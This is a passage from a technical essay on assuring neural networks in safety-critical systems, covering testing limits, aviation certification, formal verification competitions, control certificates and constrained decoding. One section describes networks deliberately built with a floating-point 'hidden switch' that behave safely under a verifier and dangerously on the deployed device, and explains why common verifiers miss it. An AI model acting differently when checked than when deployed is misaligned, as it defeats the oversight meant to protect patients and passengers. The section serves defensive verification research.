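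A good record by the developers could supply such reasons, but they would be too weak. By a similar calculation, if a development method has met its target on all $n$ previous projects, the chance that it succeeds on the next is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. Littlewood and Strigini think even this estimate is optimistic, because no two projects are alike and few methods have a documented record.

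Other writers often say the pair set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which nobody can validate software. In 2011 they denied having set one. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required, and it changes with technology. They still concluded that no method could validate the strictest requirements.

Daniels and Tudor, two software-safety consultants, think the statistical approach overstates what testing can establish. Its formulas assume that the chance of success is the same on every run, and the two offer counterexamples. A program with a 16-bit counter can work 65,535 times and fail on the next run. If a program that mishandles leap days had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each reveals little about what happens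 in the second hour.

The example of the counter doesn't apply to a network that computes each output from the current input alone, though it does apply to the surrounding software and to agents that carry earlier text forward. The leap-day example is more troubling, because a network's surroundings also change. Daniels and Tudor add that any change to the software normally means testing must start again. That includes retraining a network, which can change every weight. The 34-year test of 10,000 units would therefore have to finish without any updates.

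### How aircraft software gets approved anyway

Conventional flight software has never passed a 34-year test either. The one-in-a-billion requirement, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, even excludes software faults. Regulators instead rely on a controlled development process, which the aviation industry sets out in its DO-178C standard. Developers must provide more evidence as the consequences of failure become more serious. At the most demanding level, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, account for code that serves no requirement, and show that their tests exercise the conditions behind each decision in the program.

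None of this produces a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor point to the warning in DO-178C that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Johnson and Butler report in *Design for Validation* that the British regulator admitted it could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software.

A defender of neural networks can therefore object to a double standard. If nobody has shown by testing that conventional software meets the target, being unable to show it for a network is no reason to ban the network. This reply succeeds against the statistical argument taken by itself, but it does not show that the process behind conventional software can work for networks.

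Safety engineers do not agree on how much that process proves. Littlewood and Strigini described DO-178B, the standard's previous version, as demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can demonstrate it, accepting an insufficient method. They recall that some readers called this a caricature. In 2011 they were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what reliability a developer may claim after following its recommended practices. No one had collected data on how often properties that developers had "proved" turned out to be false.

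Daniels and Tudor prefer the DO-178C position. They believe that software's reliability is either 1 or 0, and that developers should produce evidence that it is safe for its intended use before it enters service. Littlewood and Strigini respond that disputes over which practices give better assurance are ultimately about how often accidents will follow, which is a question of probability. This seems right, but an honest estimate of that probability can be too vague to help a regulator decide.

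Very reliable software does exist. The Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for this reliability came from years of service in many copies, so an authority deciding whether to allow the first copy into service would not have had it.

### Weights without requirements

The case against neural networks is stronger when it rests on the development process rather than on testing. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) reports on a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It concludes that existing assurance methods require explicitly specified behaviour that developers can trace down to the source code. Machine learning usually provides neither the explicit specification nor the traceability.

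In conventional code, a reviewer can find the rule that stops the insulin pump when glucose is low, read it and test it on both sides of the threshold. A network might learn the same behaviour from examples, but that behaviour would depend on many weights, each of which also affects the dose at other glucose levels. A reviewer could not tell which requirement a given weight serves, or whether it serves any.

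Test coverage is also much less informative for neural networks. In ordinary software, it shows which branches the tests have never entered. A network's software runs nearly the same multiplications and additions on every input, so a single test can execute almost all of the code but reveal little about the network's behaviour. Redman and colleagues compare this to judging a guest operating system by testing the hypervisor, the program that hosts it.

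Researchers have proposed measuring a test set's coverage by counting the artificial neurons it activates, but *AFE 87* finds that studies define coverage differently and that the connection with established measures is weak. It also describes tests that check relations between outputs. For example, a self-driving car's steering angle should hardly change when software adds rain to the picture. These tests found errors in leading driving networks without anyone specifying the correct angle, but they cannot detect a network that makes the same steering error with and without the rain.

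The set of possible inputs also makes testing difficult. A greyscale picture of only 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades, has about $10^{1888}$ possible versions. Conventional programs can also have enormous input sets, but their developers can usually divide the inputs into classes that the code treats alike. Nobody has a complete description, in pixels, of the pictures that contain a pedestrian. An insulin controller that receives only six numbers avoids most of this problem because its developers can state a range for each. The objection is therefore much stronger for networks that process camera images or free text than for small networks that read a few sensors.

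Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked on the assurance of critical systems for decades, draw the strictest conclusion from the limits of testing. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they argue that assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and that this is infeasible for machine learning. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they examine AI developers' safety frameworks using the questions asked in aircraft engineering, starting with what the system is and how good it has to be.

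In their position paper that October, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write that testing is not enough, because engineers must know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties they need. They argue that training a language model to suppress harmful answers is "bound to be imperfect" because the model has huge numbers of individually rare defects. These defects are like the 5,000-year fault, but in a component that nobody can read line by line. Bloomfield and Rushby would treat every learned part as an untrusted black box and check its output from outside, instead of trying to make the model itself trustworthy.

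They overstate the contrast when they say that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works. The engineers who found the 5,000-year faults had the source code, and Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that there were no problems for which proof gave practically complete assurance. Still, a programmer who finds a fault in conventional code can usually explain it, correct it and look for the same mistake elsewhere. Developers who retrain a network to remove a failure can be much less sure that they have removed its cause, or that they haven't introduced another.

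### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to build an equivalent of the conventional process, working with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing flight software that uses neural networks. Under this approach, called learning assurance, developers specify, control and inspect the data and the training procedure, much as they do requirements and code under DO-178C.

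Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and up again through testing. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report on work from 2020 and 2021, extend the V to a W:

1. Developers derive the requirements for the learned component from those of the larger system.
2. They collect and label separate datasets for training, validation and final testing, and check that these match the requirements.
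3. They fix the candidate designs, the training method and the measures of success before training starts.
4. They train the network and choose the best version using the validation data.
5. They evaluate the chosen version on the test data and study its failures for the safety assessment.
6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's hardware and check that it has kept its performance.
7. They verify independently that the data were complete, representative and correctly used throughout.

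The sixth step matters because the aircraft's computer usually differs from the one used for training. Developers may also compress the network to make it fit. A result they established for the original network may not hold for the compressed one.

This process partly answers the traceability objection. A reviewer can trace a requirement such as "detect aircraft against low sun" to the images that represent it and to the network's score on them, though still not to a weight. If the images are missing, the reviewer can find the gap before the aircraft flies.

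The evidence in step 5, however, comes from testing, so the same limits apply to it. Suppose a network makes no errors on a million independent test images. By the rule of three, its error rate is below 3 in a million per image, with 95% confidence. At ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, that could still mean up to about one error every nine hours. Supporting a rate of $10^{-9}$ errors an hour in this way would require about $10^{14}$ test images without an error.

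A whole system can be more reliable than its network, since a tracker can keep following an aircraft that the network misses for a single frame. The tracker helps less when errors cluster, and a network that misses a white glider against a white cloud will probably miss it for many frames in a row. Cima and colleagues, who examine this combination of network and tracker, call it an essential prerequisite to check in flight that the inputs still fit the expected distribution, because distribution shift would void the test result.

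Learning assurance therefore provides an orderly process and a modest statistical bound, but not the readable design from which reviewers of conventional software get much of their confidence. It also does not yet have a long service record to make up for that.

### What the rules allow

Regulators have begun with applications in which a person or a conventional system can catch a network's errors. *AFE 87* expected the first networks in commercial aircraft to be trained in advance and not to learn in service. It thought that existing techniques might be adequate for advisory functions, but that safety-critical systems needed more research on robustness. It also judged that a simple monitor could keep a system safe enough if it detected and intercepted bad behaviour in time.

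EASA classifies applications by how much authority the AI has. Level 1 covers assistance to a human, Level 2 covers human–AI teaming, and higher levels lead to autonomy. EASA's first usable guidance, opened for consultation in April 2021, covered only Level 1. It added Level 2 in 2024 and proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. Developers also need a conventional safety assessment to decide how much assurance the network requires, because the levels don't measure how severe a failure would be. A Level 1 system only advises the pilot, but a missed warning can still contribute to a collision. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been drafting a process standard for airborne machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, to fill the gap that DO-178C leaves.

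The wording of IEC 61508 is more restrictive. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above, although this is a recommendation rather than a ban and concerns only one technique. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is broader and distinguishes AI technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no known methods are sufficient. It also considers how the AI is used, since a network that carries out a safety function needs stronger evidence than one that only helps engineers design it. As a technical report, TR 5469 sets no requirements, and ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements ISO 26262 and calls for a documented argument that an AI component meets its share of the vehicle's safety requirements.

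The example EASA and Daedalean studied most closely is a camera system that detects other aircraft. Cima and colleagues describe Daedalean's onboard vision system as "on a path to certification", and their report includes a disclaimer that it creates no expectation of future approval. EASA planned to use the traffic detector in its Level 1 guidance as an example of a system that assists the pilot.

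In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which uses neural networks to screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them. In the trial behind the decision, it missed about 13% of the patients who had more than mild disease. A trial with several hundred patients can establish a rate like that. Patients with a negative result are supposed to be screened again in 12 months, which may find disease that the first screening missed.

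## Proving limits on a network's output

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that engineers have not tested. A trained network is a fixed formula, so they can reason about its output over a whole range of inputs at once, just as one can show that $x^2+1$ is never less than 1 without trying every $x$.

The task has a standard form, which Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, apply to the laboratory's accelerators and cooling towers. An engineer picks a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, and a program called a verifier tries to show that

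$$x \in X \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in Y.$$

For the insulin pump, $X$ could contain every combination of the six readings in which glucose is low, and $Y$ could contain every flow below 0.05 units an hour. The verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$) or run out of time. A proof gives a hard bound for every input in $X$, however improbable, but its usefulness depends on how well the engineer chose $X$ and $Y$.

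### Intervals, lines and splits

The simplest method, interval propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network from one layer to the next. Take a network with two neurons that each apply ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

Consider a network that computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. Each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, so interval analysis puts $y$ between 0 and 2. But $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, so its true range is 0 to 1. An output of 2 would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval analysis misses this because it treats each appearance of a variable as a separate variable, which *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*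 (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) calls the dependency problem.

The computed range always contains the true one, so interval propagation never proves a false statement. However, it fails to prove many true statements, such as $y \le 1$ here. Splitting the input range at $x=0$ makes this bound provable. When $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs between 0 and 1. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, the first outputs between 0 and 1 and the second outputs 0. The computed range for $y$ is 0 to 1 in each half, so $y$ stays between 0 and 1 over the whole input range.

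CROWN, a method that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, avoids the split by using straight lines in place of fixed limits. If the number $z$ entering a ReLU lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at most $(x+1)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two cancels $x$ and leaves $y \le 1$. With both lower slopes set to ½, the lower lines add up to 0. CROWN therefore finds the exact range, because its limits keep track of how each neuron depends on $x$.

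Lines can also be too loose. The clamp on the insulin pump is itself a small network, and with limits of 0 and 0.5 it is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The network's true maximum output is 0.5. Interval bounds give an upper limit of 1, and the best linear bounds give 0.75. The verifier can prove the exact limit by splitting the range of $x$ at 0. For negative $x$, both neurons output 0. For positive $x$, the first ReLU equals $x$ and the second is at least $x-0.5$, so $y \le x-(x-0.5) = 0.5$.

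Verifiers repeat this process automatically in a procedure called branch and bound. They compute limits for the whole input set and, wherever the limits don't prove the property, split the set and try again on each part. They can split either the range of an input or a neuron's behaviour, with one branch assuming that the ReLU is on and the other that it is off. The search ends when they have proved the property for every part or found a counterexample in one.

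Tighter limits greatly reduce the number of pieces the input must be divided into. Proving that the clamp's output is at most 0.51 requires dividing its input range into 50 pieces using intervals alone, but only two using lines. With six inputs, dividing each into 50 pieces would produce about 16 billion boxes.

### Exact answers and why they can take so long

In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks that always reaches a definite answer given enough time. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, its input $z$ and its output $a$. It first ignores the rule $a = \max(0,z)$ and looks for values that satisfy all the linear conditions, including one that requires a forbidden network output. If a neuron breaks the rule, Reluplex adjusts $z$ or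 $a$ and continues. If repairs to the same neuron keep failing, it considers two cases, $z \ge 0$ with $a=z$ and $z \le 0$ with $a=0$.

Suppose Reluplex is used to check whether the two-neuron network can output 1.5. The simplex method might return $x=0$ with both neurons outputting 0.75, which adds up to 1.5 but breaks the ReLU rule for both neurons. Reluplex can then split the problem into two cases. If $x \ge 0$, the second neuron must output 0 and the first can output at most 1, and if $x \le 0$, the roles are reversed. The total is therefore at most 1 in both cases, which proves that the network cannot output 1.5.

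A network with $n$ neurons can have up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 neurons. A verifier rarely has to check them all, since many neurons stay on, or stay off, for every input in $X$. But Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no method can be fast on every network unless the P ≠ NP conjecture is false.

The proof works by disguising a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Let each input lie between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The formula

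$$c = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - x_A - x_B - (1-x_C)\big)$$

gives 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. An input could cheat by taking a value such as 0.5, so a second output adds up $x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$ over all the inputs, which is zero only if every $x_i$ is exactly 0 or 1. The network can make every clause equal 1 while keeping the second output at zero only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody has found a method that does.

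This result concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four verifiers solved all 100 of the contest's disguised puzzles, which had up to 100 variables each.

### Lipschitz bounds

A cheaper approach limits how quickly the output can change. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

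$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so multiplying together the most that each layer's weights can stretch any vector gives a valid constant:

$$L \le \lVert W_k\rVert \cdots \lVert W_2\rVert\,\lVert W_1\rVert.$$

If the pump's flow changes by at most 0.5 units an hour for each unit of measured glucose, a sensor error of 0.2 units can change the flow by at most 0.1 units an hour. This limit on the rate of change, called a Lipschitz constant $L$, also extends test results to untested inputs. If the network gives a flow of 0 at one tested point, the flow at any input within distance $r$ is at most $Lr$. Testing a fine enough grid would give a hard bound over the whole input set, but 100 settings for each of six readings would require a trillion tests.

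The formula often gives a constant far above the true one. In the two-neuron network, each layer can stretch a vector by $\sqrt{2}$, so the formula gives 2, although the output never changes by more than the input does. The formula assumes that both layers stretch the same direction most, but here the two directions are at right angles. If the formula overstated the stretch by a factor of two at each of ten layers, the bound would be 1,024 times too large. Other methods give tighter bounds but take more computing.

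### The drone collision-avoidance networks

Much of the early work concerned ACAS Xu, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to keep drones from hitting other aircraft. Its advice originally came from a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which researchers compressed into 45 small networks that take up a few megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

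A reviewer can look up any entry in a table, but a network also produces outputs for points between the entries. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy. One is that if the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network must not output "clear of conflict". Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 pairs of property and network to check. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

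In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds for each combination. Three verifiers settled all 186 combinations, and the overall winner often needed only about two seconds. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. A failure doesn't necessarily mean dangerous advice, because some of the properties restrict a score rather than the choice of turn. Testing alone might have missed violations that the verifiers found, and it could not have proved that the properties held in the other 139 cases.

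### What verifiers can settle in 2026

In 2025, the competition had 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, it had 11 teams and 24 regular benchmarks, which contained 3,373 problems with an average time limit of about 140 seconds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear limits whose slopes it adjusts on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on six benchmarks.

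| Networks | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
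| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The usual property to prove for image classifiers is local robustness, which means that no change to the picture within a stated limit alters the label. The transformers' labels had to stay the same when every colour value could shift by up to 1 part in 255, which a person wouldn't notice.

Networks with more parameters are not always harder to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most of its neurons fixed on or off. Verifiers also settled 20 of 21 problems about image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but those networks have only five inputs, each confined to a small range. The vision transformers are much smaller but have 3,072 inputs, all of which can change at once.

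The 94% doesn't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on new inputs. For the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks, contributors removed images that an ordinary CROWN-style method could handle, so the remaining ones are unusually hard. Other benchmarks are nearly solved. A deliberately basic verifier, which searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds once, without branching, settled 149 of 150 problems about malware classifiers.

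Konstantin Kaulen's study of six networks that he trained to be easy to verify provides a less selective measurement. One of them, which sorts pictures into ten classes, labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly. Given up to 1,000 seconds per picture, α,β-CROWN proved that the label was both correct and stable under changes of up to 2 parts in 255 for 66.0% of the pictures. For another network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 parts in 255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Designers who want stronger guarantees may therefore have to accept a less accurate network, and in a collision detector a large loss of accuracy could cause more deaths than the guarantees prevent.

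### The distance to language models

The vision transformers in the table use the same basic architecture as language models, but the 235-billion-parameter model that gave 80 different completions about Richard Feynman is about three million times larger than they are. Even for models this small, the benchmark's creators had to reduce the number of layers and replace one of the standard operations to make verification manageable. Transformers are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks because they multiply together numbers that both depend on the input, and straight lines fit a product poorly.

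Defining $X$ and $Y$ would still be difficult with faster computers. A small change to a picture is easy to describe with numbers, but "every way of asking for this drug's dose" is not. A 20-word question with ten alternatives for each word already has $10^{20}$ versions. "No dangerous advice" is equally hard to express as a set $Y$, particularly when the output is a long text.

The sentence classifiers show one way around these obstacles. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts each sentence to a list of numbers, and a small network with 30 inputs decides whether, for example, the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The researchers generated paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing the paraphrases' numbers, and used verifiers to try to prove that every point in the box receives the right label. The verifiers proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes, and the other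 662 contained counterexamples.

Not every counterexample corresponds to a real sentence, because the box may contain many points that no sentence produces. A proof covers only what happens after Sentence-BERT converts a sentence into numbers, so it guarantees nothing about a new paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box. Verifiers can prove properties of a small filter attached to a language model, but nobody in the competition tried to verify a full-size language model.

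### From one output to a control loop

Each turn a drone makes on a network's advice changes the inputs for the next piece of advice, so safety depends on the whole sequence. Suppose a machine's state $s_t$ changes according to $s_{t+1} = g(s_t,u_t)$, where the network chooses the action $u_t = f(s_t)$. A verifier can start from a set of possible states, bound the network's outputs over that set, and compute a set that contains every possible next state. Repeating this gives a reachable set for each step, and the machine is safe over those steps if none of the sets contains a dangerous state.

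The dependency problem becomes much worse in a loop. Suppose the state starts between −1 and 1, the machine follows $s_{t+1}=s_t+u_t$, and the controller outputs $u_t=-0.5\,s_t$. The true state halves at every step and is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. Intervals treat $s_t$ and $u_t$ as unrelated, so the computed range grows by half at every step and reaches ±58 after ten, and the proof fails even though the controller works. Linear limits would cancel the shared terms and give the right answer here, but with curved dynamics some overestimation usually remains and builds up. Fink and colleagues note that most methods of this type only cover a fixed number of steps.

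Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, allow for this growth when they design the controller. They start with a model-predictive controller, which plans ahead at every step as in LeCun's proposal, and train a network to imitate it with much less computing. If the network's output always stays within $\epsilon$ of the planner's, the state can differ from the $n$-step prediction by at most

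$$\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}\,L_u\,\epsilon,$$

where $L$ and $L_u$ limit how strongly the next state responds to the current state and to the control input. With $L=1.2$, $L_u=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this is 0.26 after 10 steps and 11.8 after 30. The planner therefore keeps a margin of this size from every limit, so a long planning horizon can leave it with no permitted plan at all.

The researchers guarantee $\epsilon$ using Lipschitz constants and training examples spaced closely enough to cover the set of states. The planner's guarantees then also hold for the network, without a separate verifier or a backup controller. They demonstrated the method on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables. Covering a larger state space at the same spacing would take exponentially more examples.

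### Training a controller together with its proof

Engineers can also prove safety for all future time without computing the reachable set at each step. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the state with three properties, for some levels $\gamma \le \delta < \eta$:

- $B(s) \le \gamma$ at every possible starting state.
- $B(s) \ge \eta$ at every unsafe state.
- If $B(s) \le \delta$, then $B$ is still at most $\delta$ one step later.

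A machine that starts below $\delta$ can then never rise above it, where all the unsafe states are. For the halving controller, suppose that states beyond ±2 are unsafe. The absolute value of the state, which the two-neuron network from the interval example computes, works as a certificate with $\gamma=\delta=1$ and $\eta=2$. Each condition concerns at most one step, so a verifier for single outputs can check it.

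For complicated machines, researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate. They used to train it on sampled states and then run a verifier, which often found that the conditions failed between the samples. Several teams now use the verifier's limits during training. The program measures how far these limits violate the conditions across each region of states and adjusts the controller and certificate to reduce the total violation. When the total reaches zero, the conditions hold at every state in those regions.

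*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on a network's output for machines subject to random disturbances. It uses a certificate, a function of the machine's state that is at most 1 at the start, is at least $\beta$ in unsafe states, and falls on average until the machine reaches its goal. The machine then reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least $1-1/\beta$, which is 99% if $\beta=100$. The method divides the state space into cells, and the number of cells limits it to about five state variables. An alternative that uses sampled states can produce certificates for systems with at least ten variables. It guarantees, with high confidence, that the conditions hold everywhere except in a small region, where they may fail.

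Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a controller for a quadrotor drone with ten state variables in under ten minutes, not counting compilation time. Their certificate shows that any two paths of the drone get steadily closer together, in a suitable measure of distance, as long as they and the shortest route between them stay inside a verified region. A drone following a planned path would therefore return to it after a disturbance. A designer would still need to show separately that the drone stays in the region.

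Whether the proof succeeds can depend on how the formula is written. The proof requires a certain quantity never to be positive. In a one-variable example, interval limits put this quantity between −5.75 and 1.5 when the formula is written in the usual form and between −5 and 0 when it is written in an algebraically equivalent form, so only the second form gives a proof. For the ten-variable drone, a theorem reduced the number of extreme cases to check from more than $10^{30}$ to 1,024.

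Other systems have a structure that allows proofs at a much larger scale. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a road network with 1,000. In a monotone system, raising any state or input never lowers any later state. The worst case in a box of states is therefore at its upper corner, so the method checks corners instead of searching the whole box. It also requires that any state above an unsafe state be unsafe, as in traffic when adding cars only makes a jam worse.

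Blood glucose does not fit this pattern, because it can be dangerously high or low, and more insulin lowers it. Alavi and colleagues respond that any system can be represented as part of a larger monotone one, so the assumption is less restrictive than it appears. They also need to know in advance that the system is monotone, since their method can access it only through a simulator. A proof about the simulator, like proofs about the equations in the drone and reactor studies, applies to the real machine only as far as the model matches it.

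### Proofs about real numbers, computers that round

Most verifiers prove statements about exact arithmetic, but the computer in a pump or aircraft rounds after almost every operation. A network whose exact output never exceeds 5 might therefore output slightly more than 5 when it runs. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed in 2020 that rounding can invalidate a verifier's conclusion. They looked for pictures that were only just provably robust, then found permitted changes that altered the network's label on a real computer.

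In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity made a stronger attack. They built networks that change their behaviour when they detect a different order or precision of arithmetic, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The networks can do this because a sum such as $0.1 + 10^{20} - 10^{20}$ comes to 0.1 or 0 in floating-point arithmetic, depending on the order of addition. If the verifier and the device add in different orders, a malicious designer could use the result as a hidden switch that makes the network behave safely in the verifier and dangerously on the device.

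Some verifiers account for their own rounding errors by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. This isn't enough to catch the hidden switch, because a verifier that cancels the large numbers first has almost no rounding to account for. It correctly places the exact sum at about 0.1, while the device computes 0.

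One remedy is to add a margin that covers the device's rounding in any order. If a neuron adds up $n$ products $w_i x_i$, a standard result in numerical analysis limits the error to about

$$n\,u \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i x_i|,$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error in one rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic $u$ is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. For 50 products whose sizes add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.0003. A verifier can carry these errors through the layers and prove the property with that much room to spare. Numbers like $10^{20}$ would make the margin enormous, so the proof would fail and the malicious network would not pass. The cost is that some safe networks whose outputs come very close to a limit will also fail.

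Manufacturers can instead use routines that always add in the same order, like those that made the 1,000 Feynman completions identical, so that the verifier has only one calculation to analyse. In networks that use whole numbers, the order of addition doesn't affect the result, provided no sum grows too large for the computer to store. Fink and colleagues also suggest general software-checking tools, which can analyse the code for the device's own platform. EASA's learning-assurance process needs this type of evidence after developers convert a network for the aircraft's computer. However, these tools can handle only much smaller networks than α,β-CROWN can.

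For an ordinary network with ordinary weights, rounding causes problems near the limits, but it is not a reason to reject proofs altogether. The competition's organisers ran into these problems when judging counterexamples. In 2026 they required the input to lie exactly within $X$, and they ran the network in one fixed software environment to check whether the output broke the rule. If the output fell short of breaking it by no more than 0.0001, they did not penalise the verifier, but they also did not use the counterexample to overrule another verifier's proof.

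Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. The winner of the 2026 competition gave one incorrect answer, the fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94, and an unfinished newcomer gave 955, largely because of a last-minute mistake in how it reported counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a false proof is harder to catch. One verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems, compared with the winner's 123. The benchmark's creators had removed nearly all the pictures with known counterexamples, so false proofs on those problems would have been hard to detect. ACT had given ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

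A verifier could write out each proof step by step for a much simpler program to check, as Lean does for mathematics. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition. Such proofs would be useful for Vibecheck, the runner-up, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, but without such proofs a regulator would have to trust or review a large program that a language model mostly wrote.

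## Constrained decoding and output layers that cannot break a rule

Verifying a full-size language model is infeasible, but a designer can change the step that turns its scores into text without changing the model itself. The clamp on the insulin pump works this way for a single number. The equivalent for language models is constrained decoding, where at each step the decoder removes every token that would break a formal rule. Because the rule acts on the scores rather than the weights, a model with 235 billion parameters is no harder to constrain than a small one. The bound holds for every prompt, including a malicious one. Rounding differences on a busy server may change which of two nearly tied allowed tokens is chosen, but they can't bring back a token that the decoder has removed.

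### From a grammar to a mask

Suppose a language model runs the pump, and the pump accepts only two kinds of command: "Hold", or "Give" followed by a dose from 0.0 to 5.0 and the word "units". A program compiles these rules into an automaton, a table of states that lists which characters may come next in each. The part for the dose looks like this:

| Dose written so far | Characters allowed next |
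|---|---|
| nothing | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| a digit from 0 to 4 | decimal point |
| 5 | decimal point |
| a digit from 0 to 4 and a point | any digit |
| 5 and a point | 0 |

Each time the model produces scores for the next token, the decoder does the following:

1. It looks up the automaton's current state.
2. It finds the tokens that the automaton can read from there and that still leave some valid ending possible.
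3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. (In practice, the software sets those tokens' scores to minus infinity before the softmax.)
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum and samples.

If $p(v \mid y)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ after the text $y$, and $L(y)$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens, the decoder samples from

$$q(v \mid y) = \frac{p(v \mid y)}{L(y)} \text{ if } v \text{ is allowed, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

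*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes constrained decoding as compatible with any decoding method, greedy or random, as long as the software has access to the probabilities for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI's service did not provide them at the time. The technique has since become standard in software that runs open models. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Parser Already Knows* that the serving programs SGLang and vLLM both include it.

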